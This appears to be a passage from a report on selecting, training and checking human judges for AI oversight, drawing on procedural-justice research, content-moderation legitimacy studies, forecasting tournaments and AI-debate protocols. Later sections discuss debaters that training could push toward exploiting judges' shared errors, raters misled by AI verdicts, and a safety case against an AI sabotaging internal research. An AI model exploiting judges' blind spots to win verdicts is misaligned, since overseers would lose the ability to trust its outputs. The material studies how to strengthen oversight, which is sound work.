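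Strict criteria can reduce outside scrutiny if the law excuses developers who can't find anyone suitable. Under the EU code, a signatory that searches properly but fails to appoint a qualified external evaluator can proceed without one, although it must account for the extra uncertainty. The fewer people who qualify, the more often this could happen. A regulator could prevent this by finding and assigning the evaluator itself.

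## Whose verdict will people accept?

People are more willing to accept an unwelcome verdict if they had a chance to put their case to a judge they consider fair. In surveys about online content, Americans rate experts as more legitimate judges than small groups of ordinary users, but they rate larger lay panels whose members have passed a knowledge test about as highly as experts. This evidence doesn't show whether people ought to accept the judges they do.

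### Why losers accept a verdict

In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker studied what makes a way of settling disputes seem fair. They distinguished process control, which is influence over the evidence and arguments the decision-maker hears, from decision control, which is influence over the outcome. MacCoun explains in *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (2005) that people keep both when they bargain with each other, keep only process control in an adversarial trial, and give up both to an inquisitor who gathers the evidence.

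Thibaut and Walker described several procedures to American students without using words such as "lawyer" or "judge". A strong majority thought the fairest procedure was one in which advocates argued for each side and a third party then decided. Later studies found the same preference in European countries with inquisitorial courts, while people in Asian countries tended to divide their support between this procedure and mediation.

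Real litigants also care about being heard. In the 1980s, New Jersey introduced informal arbitration hearings for car accident claims of up to $15,000, hoping to reduce its courts' workload. The hearings were so popular that the share of cases settled privately fell from 92% to 45%. Litigants said that telling their side of the story mattered more to them than winning or saving money. In a later study of arbitration in federal courts, people's views of the procedure were a better predictor of whether they accepted an award than its size was (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.20).

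In *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988), the psychologist Tom Tyler analysed interviews with 652 Chicago residents who had recently dealt with the police or courts. Seven things independently affected whether they thought the authorities had acted fairly: effort to be fair, honesty, ethical conduct, a chance to present their case, the quality of the decision, a chance to correct errors, and lack of bias. Because impartiality is only one of the seven, the patients' group in the warfarin dispute might still reject the haematologist's verdict if she gave up her consulting fees but refused to look at the cases the group had collected.

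AI debate resembles the adversarial procedure that the students in Thibaut and Walker's experiments preferred, but the people affected have process control only if they can influence what the debaters argue. For example, the patients' group could give the AI critic its own evidence and check that the critic used it.

A procedure that people like may still serve them badly. MacCoun warns that the wish to be heard leaves people open to manipulation, since an organisation could hold a respectful hearing and then ignore what they said. Thibaut and Walker also found that adversarial presentation gave decision-makers a more biased selection of the facts than a neutral investigator did.

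### Experts, laypeople and algorithms

In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) directly compared how people view different kinds of judge deciding whether to remove social media posts. They showed 93 American Facebook users four decisions each, drawn from nine posts that people disagreed about, and randomly varied whether each post stayed up and who had supposedly decided. Participants then answered five questions about how satisfied they were with the decision, how trustworthy and fair the judge was, and whether Facebook should keep using this kind of judge and give it authority.

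The answers added up to a score between 5 and 25. Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 points higher than juries of users. The panels' one-point lead over paid contractors was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues had expected juries to do best because they are independent of the platform and represent its users. But participants worried that jurors would impose their own views, and few mentioned independence when they explained their choices.

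At the end, participants named the most and least trustworthy and impartial of the four. Some named more than one.

| Judge | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
| Jury of users | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |
| Paid contractor | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |

About half the participants considered the algorithm the most impartial judge, yet a third trusted it least, often because they thought it performed poorly or couldn't understand context. Perceived impartiality may therefore do little to make people trust an AI judge if they doubt its competence.

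Whether people agreed with the decision mattered far more than who made it. Moving from the strongest disagreement to the strongest agreement raised the score by about 7.4 points, four times the largest gap between judges. A developer that surveyed people only about verdicts they liked would learn little about whether they accepted the judge.

In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) told 3,000 Americans to suppose that they disagreed with the verdicts of imaginary panels that decided whether online content was harmfully misleading. Each participant rated 20 panels. The figures below are average ratings out of 7, calculated from the study's estimates. Except in the last two rows, panel members worked separately and lay members had passed no test.

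| Who decides | Legitimacy |
|---|---|
| Three specialists in the subject | 4.17 |
| Three professional fact-checkers | 4.14 |
| Three journalists | 3.72 |
| Three laypeople, politically balanced | 3.61 |
| Three laypeople, nationally representative | 3.45 |
| Three users of the platform | 3.15 |
| Computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| Head of the company | 2.79 |
| Coin flip | 2.78 |
| 30 laypeople, politically balanced, tested, with discussion | 4.15 |
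| 30 laypeople, nationally representative, tested, with discussion | 4.21 |

The test, which covered news knowledge and reasoning, raised the ratings of lay panels. So did discussion and an increase from three members to 30, but panels of 3,000 were rated no higher than panels of 30. Discussion also raised the specialists' rating, to about 4.33. In choices between two panels, participants picked the best lay panels 67–68% of the time, negligibly more often than specialists who could discuss the content (66%).

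Republicans rated expert panels lower than Democrats did, and they preferred the best lay panels to the best expert panels, while Democrats preferred the expert panels. But a knowledge test made lay panels more acceptable to Republicans too, so Martel and colleagues suggest that Republicans object more to who the experts are than to expertise itself. If the same is true of AI, a developer facing a distrustful public might do better with a large lay panel whose members have passed a knowledge test than with more eminent professors.

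The panels in this survey were hypothetical, and participants saw no actual verdicts. What reassures people may also not improve accuracy. Discussion made panels more acceptable in this survey, but in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, discussing AI debates didn't make people more accurate.

People also trust a verdict more when it comes with reasons. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) showed 1,810 Americans a mix of misleading and accurate posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' trust averaged 0.59 for an unexplained warning from experts, 0.57 for one from other users, and 0.63 for a note by users explaining what was wrong. The explanation made more difference than the source. The experiment didn't include explanations by experts, which people might have trusted even more.

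### Are acceptable judges accurate?

Politically balanced lay groups can come close to professional fact-checkers on some material. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 articles that Facebook's systems had flagged for checking. Three professionals researched each article, while 1,128 laypeople rated articles after reading only the headline and opening sentence. All three professionals put an article in the same category only 49% of the time, and the average correlation between their accuracy ratings was 0.62.

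When laypeople could see who had published the article, the average rating of eight of them had a correlation of 0.58 with the professionals' average. With 22 laypeople it was 0.66, higher than the correlation between professionals. But this comparison flatters the laypeople, because an average of three professionals is less noisy than any one of them. If the professionals were equally consistent with one another, 0.66 with their average would correspond to about

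0.66 × √((1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3) ≈ 0.57

with a single professional. That is slightly below 0.62, but still impressive for people who spent about 36 seconds on each article.

Given one true article and one that wasn't, a group of 26 laypeople rated the true one higher 86% of the time. The figure was at least 90% for articles on which the professionals were unanimous and below 80% for the rest. Choosing only people with above-average political knowledge didn't significantly improve a group of 26, but it roughly halved the number of people needed to match the professionals. A knowledge test may therefore make a small panel more accurate as well as more acceptable.

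Lay groups did worse on fresh stories from unreliable publishers. *A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021) describes a study in which about 90 Americans a day and a group of professional fact-checkers assessed 135 popular articles within 72 hours of publication. Individual professionals matched their colleagues' most common verdict 72.8% of the time. Ordinary and politically balanced groups stayed below 63%, and groups with high political knowledge reached 64%. Many of the articles Allen and colleagues used were months or years old, so the facts were better established. Laypeople judging a new AI model would be closer to the situation with fresh stories, since they would have to assess claims that nobody had yet had time to investigate.

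### Requiring agreement between opposing sides

X's Community Notes system builds political balance into the verdict itself. Users write notes to correct misleading posts, and other users rate them. X originally published notes by majority vote, but in March 2022 it began to require approval from people with different points of view, as Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, recount. The core of the current method, which Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out, is a formula that predicts each rating:

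rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The program estimates these quantities from past ratings. If people on one side praise a note and those on the other reject it, the last term, which represents viewpoint, accounts for the pattern and the note's helpfulness stays low. Its estimated helpfulness rises when both sides praise it, because viewpoint can't explain those ratings. X generally publishes a note only if its helpfulness is at least 0.40 and it meets other conditions.

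Published Community Notes seem to be accurate, at least on COVID-19 vaccines. Researchers, including an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, checked a random sample of 205 notes on the subject and found 97% entirely accurate, according to ASCP's *Community Notes On X Debunk COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds* (2024). This success by lay writers may still depend on experts, because *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that note-writers frequently rely on professional fact-checkers' work.

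The system's main weakness is that it rarely reaches a verdict. Laprevotte reports that X publishes only 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the original post. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok, X's AI assistant, to verify. Only 3.3% carried a published note, and nobody had written a note for 84.4%. The rules also bar published notes from saying that a post is true, so an accurate post that people doubt can't receive a favourable verdict.

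Some of the missing notes are probably good. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found that, in simulations with realistic numbers of ratings, the method consistently suppressed more than 40% of helpful notes. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated 5–20% of raters could block the notes they targeted.

Agreement between opposing groups is also an imperfect sign of truth. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* considers a similar system at Meta, which owns Facebook and created the board. It warns that a system that measures disagreement along a single dimension could publish misleading notes about a minority when the majority groups agree with the notes.

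A developer could require the same kind of agreement before declaring its chatbot's medical advice safe. Supporters of both the developer and the patients' group would have to approve the finding. This would protect against a panel packed by one side, but either side could block a correct verdict by refusing to accept any evidence against its position. When X doesn't publish a note, the post stays as it was. But a regulator can't avoid deciding whether to let a model be used, because leaving it available and withdrawing it both have consequences.

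### Does knowing better give someone the right to decide?

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the political philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing more about a political question doesn't by itself entitle someone to decide it for others. He accepts that political questions can have better and worse answers and that some people know more about them than others. But he thinks that moving from expertise to authority requires a further argument, and he calls skipping it the expert/boss fallacy. His objection is, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

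Estlund holds that an argument for giving the wise authority must be one that every reasonable point of view could accept, and people can reasonably disagree about who the wise are. Suppose a country gave graduates extra votes because education improves political judgment. Graduates might also share biases that come from their class or upbringing. Even if the country corrected for the known biases, others could reasonably suspect that some remained undiscovered. The same objection applies to a panel of AI researchers deciding how much risk the public should bear, even if none of them owns shares in a developer.

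Estlund still thinks accuracy matters. A coin flip treats everyone equally, but it would be a poor way to make laws. He defends democracy partly by arguing that it tends to make better decisions than chance, in a way that people with different outlooks can accept.

One reply is that factual questions call for competence and gain little from representation. If the bus driver asks whether ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding for someone taking warfarin, the haematologist who answers isn't giving him an order. She needs to be right, and a panel that mirrors the population couldn't replace someone who can read the trials. Jason Brennan, another political philosopher, goes further in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), arguing that people subject to high-stakes decisions have a right to competent decision-makers, just as a defendant could justly complain about a jury that ignored the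 evidence.

Brennan's argument is a good reason to exclude incompetent judges, but it doesn't establish which of the competent ones should decide. An expert's factual finding can also turn into a decision that binds other people. When the haematologist reports a bleeding rate, she is giving advice. If a rule requires the developer to withdraw the chatbot whenever she calls it unsafe, she is also deciding how safe it has to be, and her medical degree doesn't entitle her to decide that for everyone.

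### Secure code, fair answers and mixed questions

Thibaut and Walker made a similar distinction in 1978. They thought a neutral investigator was best for "truth conflicts" and an adversarial hearing for "conflicts of interest". MacCoun finds this division hard to sustain in practice, as it is in AI oversight, where many verdicts involve both kinds of conflict.

Whether a program contains a flaw that lets an attacker read private files is almost purely a question of fact. A security specialist can demonstrate the flaw by reading a file, and laypeople's opinions wouldn't change the result. The public has good reason to want a specialist who is competent and honest, but not to require that the specialist share its politics. Public acceptance of the verdict could still matter if users had to install an inconvenient repair.

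Economists can check the wage figures in a chatbot's answer about immigration, but expertise can't settle how much space the answer should give to national identity or to the interests of migrants. People with opposing views have a claim to help judge the answer because it is supposed to be fair to them. But they should learn about any factual errors before they vote, or they could rate an answer as balanced because it repeats a misconception both sides share.

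The warfarin dispute is a mixed case, and the value question affects even how sure a judge needs to be. Suppose that approving dangerous advice would be k times as bad as rejecting safe advice. If p is the probability that the advice is dangerous, approving it does less expected harm when k × p is smaller than 1 − p, which means that

p < 1 / (1 + k).

Someone who thinks a wrongful approval is three times as bad as a wrongful rejection should approve the advice if p is below 25%. Someone who thinks it is nine times as bad should require p to be below 10%. If the haematologist puts p at 15%, these two people will reach opposite verdicts while agreeing on all the medical facts. She can estimate p, but people who would bear the risk need to be involved in choosing k.

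Whoever separates the two questions also gains power. If the haematologist counts only bleeds, she leaves out patients who stay in pain because a cautious chatbot told them to avoid every painkiller. Her estimate could be accurate and still steer the lay panel. So before she begins, the patients' group and the developer should be able to propose outcomes for her to measure.

### Asking the public how AI should behave

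Developers have started to consult the public on questions of value. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide about how the company's models should behave. OpenAI found that their views largely agreed with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the behaviour it wants, and changed the document in response to some of the disagreements.

The participants lived in 19 countries, according to a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI had selected the prompts in advance, and they covered subjects on which people's values differ. Participants also rated six criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add their own. But OpenAI didn't show these additions to other participants, so no one else could support them.

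In Thibaut and Walker's terms, participants had some process control but no decision control, because OpenAI chose the prompts and decided which changes to adopt. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an exercise that gave the public more influence over the agenda. It used Polis, a website where participants write short statements and vote on one another's, to draw up principles for training a model. The organisers still had to turn the statements into a usable set.

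A sample of 1,000 is large enough for overall averages but small for comparing countries. If OpenAI had recruited equally from all 19 countries, it would have had about 53 people from each. Even with random selection, a figure of 50% for one country would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Such a sample would also include very few people who take warfarin, who have the most to lose from careless advice about it. A developer consulting the public on medical answers would need to recruit extra patients and report their views separately, so that the majority's preferences didn't hide them.

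## How can judges be selected, trained and checked?

The most direct way to find good judges is to test them on questions whose answers the developer already knows. Forecasting tournaments suggest that people who do best on such tests tend to keep doing well, and that short training improves results modestly. Help from an AI assistant is riskier because it can make judges less likely to correct the AI's mistakes. Some researchers are therefore trying to design debates that reach the right verdict even when the judge is sometimes wrong.

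### Testing accuracy, confidence and even-handedness

A knowledge test makes lay panels more acceptable to the public, but knowledge is only part of judging well. A developer could instead give candidates practice debates on questions that specialists have settled but the candidates can't answer unaided, as in the sandwiching experiments. It would record each verdict and how sure the candidate was, then work out the candidate's Brier score, the measure from the COVID-19 experiment on which lower is better:

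Brier score = average of (p − o)²,

where p is the probability the judge gives to the verdict they choose, and o is 1 if that verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose the haematologist and a pharmacist each judge 20 practice debates and get 16 right. The haematologist is 99% sure every time, which gives her a score of about 0.20. The pharmacist is 95% sure in 12 debates and gets them all right. He is 60% sure in the other eight and gets four right, so his score is about 0.11. The developer could rely on his confident verdicts and send the eight doubtful ones to someone else. The developer couldn't sort the haematologist's verdicts this way, because she is as sure of the four she gets wrong as of the 16 she gets right.

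A judge can also be accurate on average and still favour one side. To detect this, the organisers can test the judge on equal numbers of similarly difficult debates in which the developer is right and in which the patients' group is right. If the haematologist is correct in 90% of debates when the developer is right and 60% when the patients' group is right, her overall accuracy is 75%, the same as that of someone who scores 75% on both. But she sides with the developer in 65% of the debates, although it is right in only half. With 50 debates of each kind, chance alone would very rarely produce a gap of 30 points.

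The organisers should also swap the speaking order, since order may have mattered a great deal in the detective-story debates. They could show candidates the same transcript, but exchange the labels "developer" and "patients' group" for some of them, to test whether people respond to the names or the arguments. These tests measure whether candidates are fair, whereas lawyers questioning potential jurors mostly have to ask them whether they can be.

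A candidate can score well on a single test by luck. If 1,000 candidates would each answer 70% of questions correctly in the long run, about 18 of them would score 84% or more on a 50-question test. A developer should retest the top scorers on new questions before appointing them.

### What forecasting tournaments found

The US intelligence community sponsored tournaments in which university groups recruited people to estimate the probability of world events. The winner, the Good Judgment Project, inspired Irving and Askell's hope of finding "superjudges". According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project recruited thousands of volunteers online, scored them with a version of the Brier score, and each year put the top 2% into teams of "superforecasters".

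*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that these people stayed accurate two years in a row, on hundreds of questions across many topics. If they had just been lucky, their results should have fallen back towards the average. Part of their success may have come from working together, because the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* reports that they were more likely than other groups to share news and question their teammates. The tournament therefore doesn't show how well they would have done alone.

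Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 volunteers, who were already above average in intelligence and political knowledge. So the results support choosing among competent people by their record, but not ignoring competence.

Less than an hour of training also improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with a control group, according to *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016). That would lower a score of 0.20 to between about 0.18 and 0.19. Forecasters learned to start from how often similar events had happened before and to average several estimates when they had them (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, 2014). According to *Better forecasting*, a set of course notes, there is limited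 evidence that teaching people to overcome their biases improves their decisions, and this training is a rare exception.

Even this exception is in some doubt. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* re-examines the 2014 data to see how uncontrolled differences in method affected the conclusions about teams and training. For example, someone who answers easier questions, or answers closer to the event, will get a better score without being more skilled.

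Judging AI systems differs from forecasting in two ways. Nobody had trained an AI system to mislead the forecasters, and every question they answered eventually had a clear outcome. Oversight matters most on questions that nobody can yet answer, which may be harder than any the developer can put in a test. A judge who reliably spots dangerous drug advice might be poor at deciding whether a safety test would catch a deceptive model.

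A developer can reduce this problem by grouping its test questions by difficulty. If a candidate is right on 90% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones, the 60% is the better estimate of their accuracy on the real work, though it may still be too high. The developer could also ask candidates to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run yet, then score the predictions once the results are in.

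Once judges are at work, the developer can mix cases with known answers into their ordinary ones without telling them which are which. This would show whether a judge's accuracy was slipping. Some of these cases would contain a real fault, which might also help auditors stay attentive when almost everything else they see is harmless.

### Checklists and written reasons

In *Blinking on the Bench* (2007), Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich suggested similar aids for judges in court. They gave American trial judges three short problems that tempt people into an intuitive but wrong answer, and on average the judges got fewer than half right. The researchers recommended that judges write out their reasons more often and use checklists, to make them examine their first impressions. The test did not show that either proposal would make rulings more accurate.

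People can write down plausible reasons for a verdict they have already reached. German psychologists filled in an evidence grid when assessing an abuse allegation, and it made no detectable difference either. A checklist seems more promising when it names a specific fault that people often miss. An item such as "Did the graders know which chatbot wrote each answer?" would at least point the bus driver to a flaw whose importance mock jurors tended to overlook.

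Giving judges more time to reflect might also help, but AISI lists as an open question whether the benefit would justify having fewer ratings to train on.

### Help from AI assistants

Researchers have tested AI assistance for human raters more thoroughly. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had people check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

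Jain and colleagues then gave separate groups of raters nine kinds of help on the same 280 sentences. Only a list of search results and quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, clearly improved accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Raters with this evidence did better than unaided raters when the verdict they hadn't seen was right (79.3% compared with 71.3%), and no worse when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better still when the verdict was right, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Seeing two AI outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate, neither helped nor hurt accuracy.

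Combining the AI's confident verdicts with those of people who were shown evidence brought accuracy to 91.3%. Practice may explain some of that gain, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, individual raters from the same pool reached 82.7% on the full set without help. The evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A developer would need to keep retesting an assistant as its judges improved.

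In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. They combined three people's answers by vote and tested two kinds of AI help. In one, Anthropic's Sonnet suggested up to three answers with reasons, in random order. In the other, Gemini split the task into parts and filled in those for which its confidence was high.

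| Help | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy where the assisting model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 36.7% (Sonnet), 36.2% (Gemini) |
| Suggested answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| Task split into parts by Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy changed little because people did better on questions the model got right. But they corrected the model's mistakes much less often, and correcting mistakes is the purpose of oversight. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with suggested answers and to 84.9% with split tasks. Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, so differences between the groups might explain part of the decline.

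On 12.7% of the questions, unaided people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so always choosing the better answer would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. But it was hard to know when to choose the human answer. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data and methods, and even the best rule for each averaged 0.3 points below always using the human or the AI, whichever was more accurate overall.

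These results suggest that a developer should measure how often each candidate corrects the model when it is wrong, as well as the candidate's overall accuracy. The developer should also ask for a verdict before showing the candidate any AI advice.

### Designing debate for flawed judges

Even carefully chosen judges will have some systematic errors. Irving has proposed changing the rules of debate to allow for them. The argument in Irving (2025), *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, runs as follows:

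1. Imagine a procedure that breaks a hard question into smaller ones until people can answer them. If someone ran it in full and people made no mistakes, the result would be safe to act on.
2. Running it in full would cost far too much, so a debate explores only part of it.
3. People do make mistakes. Asking more of them can remove noise, but not errors that they share.
4. Assume that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of some range of questions, and that nobody knows which ones.
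5. Require the debate to be safe wherever those errors fall.

To meet this requirement, Irving has Alice argue that a claim is true and Bob argue that it is false, and lets Bob change some of the human answers. Bob may choose any set of questions, up to a fraction ε of the whole range, and replace the answers to them with whatever he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, Alice can win only with an argument that still holds after Bob's changes.

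If an argument about ibuprofen depends on 200 claims all being true, Bob can defeat it by overturning one. An argument that the advice is dangerous because most of 100 hospital studies found extra bleeding is much harder to defeat. If 70 studies found it, Bob must overturn 20 to remove the majority. The drawback of this protection is that Alice will lose when a claim is true but every argument for it is fragile.

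It is hard to decide which questions the error rate ε should cover. Suppose haematologists are wrong on 10,000 of a million ordinary medical questions, or 1%. A debate might need answers to only 200 questions, and all 200 could be among those 10,000, especially if training had taught the debaters to seek them out. Irving's alternative is to measure errors on the questions that trained debaters actually bring to the judge. The developer can see those questions, but still has to find out how often people answer them wrongly.

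In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai raised the related concern that the questions relevant to one debate might be such a tiny fraction of the range that Bob could overturn all of them without exceeding ε. Alice could then lose even with a strong argument.

Dai also asked how anyone would choose ε, since many of the questions have no known answers to compare with the human ones. Irving replied that a larger, more expert team with more time can sometimes produce better answers, and the developer can count how often ordinary judges differ from that team. Otherwise, Irving said, the developer could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress, then lower it slightly.

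The first method misses errors that both groups make. If ordinary judges differ from the expert team on 4% of questions, and both are wrong in the same way on another 3%, the developer would set ε at 4% when the true figure could be 7%. The second method, which Irving conceded "isn't amazing", finds the most protection that a developer's resources allow, and this may be less than the developer needs.

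### Where the safety case depends on people

Irving's proposal addresses a gap in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which he co-wrote with Marie Buhl and others. The sketch sets out how a developer might argue that an AI system doing research inside the company won't sabotage it. The developer would have to show that training had taught the system to debate well, that debating well means giving correct answers, that the system keeps giving them in use, and that its occasional errors can't cause a disaster.

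The second of these steps relies on human judgment. A simulated human judge would decide the debates in training, so the developer must show that people's systematic errors are small and that the simulation adds few of its own. Choosing excellent judges would help only with the human errors.

The sketch proposes gathering evidence from trial debates, where people's verdicts can be checked against known answers in fields such as mathematics. It acknowledges that good results there may not carry over to other fields, that people may have biases nobody has noticed, and that it is unclear how small the errors need to be. It describes getting good human input as likely to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

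The sketch also proposes putting each finished research paper through several debates and using it only if it passes all of them. This would catch some papers that passed one debate by luck, but it would not catch a flaw that every judge overlooks.

### Could a few excellent judges be enough?

Expert judges would be easier to afford if each debate needed very little of their time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how much of a debate the judge must read. In their method, Alice writes out every step of a long calculation and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge checks only whether that step follows from its two inputs. For a calculation with m steps, the judge needs to read at most

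log₂(m) + 3

bits, where a bit is a single 0 or 1. Reading which step Bob means takes log₂(m) bits, and checking it takes three. That is about 23 bits for a million steps and 43 for a trillion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of around 20 for a problem whose input is a million bits long.

Most of those 20 bits only identify where the judge should look, so in principle one careful human check can settle the debate. But the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who applies an exact rule without error. There is no exact rule for checking whether a trial made adequate allowance for patients' ages. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many judgments a debate about human values would need.

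With realistic debaters, Bob may be unable to find the faulty step. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* by banning arguments that a few small errors could overturn. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of published studies support a claim, when fewer than half do. She must be lying about at least a sixth of all studies. If Bob checks one at random from the two-thirds she counts as supportive, he has at least a one in four chance of exposing a lie, even if he doesn't know which ones she lied about. But if Alice says that 50 out of 99 studies support her, a single lie could decide the matter, so Bob can win by pointing this out.

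The debate then moves to the study Bob picked, which Alice must break down in the same way, until a person judges one small claim. If Bob has a one in four chance at each level, a run with two levels catches a false answer at least one time in 16, and a run with five levels at least one time in 1,024. To be 95% sure of catching it, the organisers would need about 47 runs with two levels or 3,070 with five. Each run takes one human judgment, not counting any that the debaters consult while preparing. Li and colleagues proved that no method can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box that it can only question.

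At ten minutes per judgment, 47 runs would take about eight hours, so a regulator could use carefully vetted specialists for a shallow debate on one important safety claim. The 3,070 runs would take over 500 hours. Specialists could not judge every debate in training, because a million debates with one ten-minute judgment each would take one person working full time more than 80 years. They would be more useful for building a simulated judge and checking its verdicts.

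Repeated runs also require very accurate judges. Under the rules that Li and colleagues propose, Alice is caught if the judge rejects her final claim in any run. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of true claims at random, an honest Alice has a 61% chance of at least one wrongful rejection in 47 runs. Having three people judge each claim would make wrongful rejections rarer and still take only about 24 hours, but it wouldn't help if all three shared a mistaken belief. The studies could share a mistake too. If 30 of them relied on the same faulty hospital records, one error would appear as 30 separate pieces of support in a majority count. This is a form of the problem with correlated evidence, which Bowkis and colleagues think debate has yet to solve.
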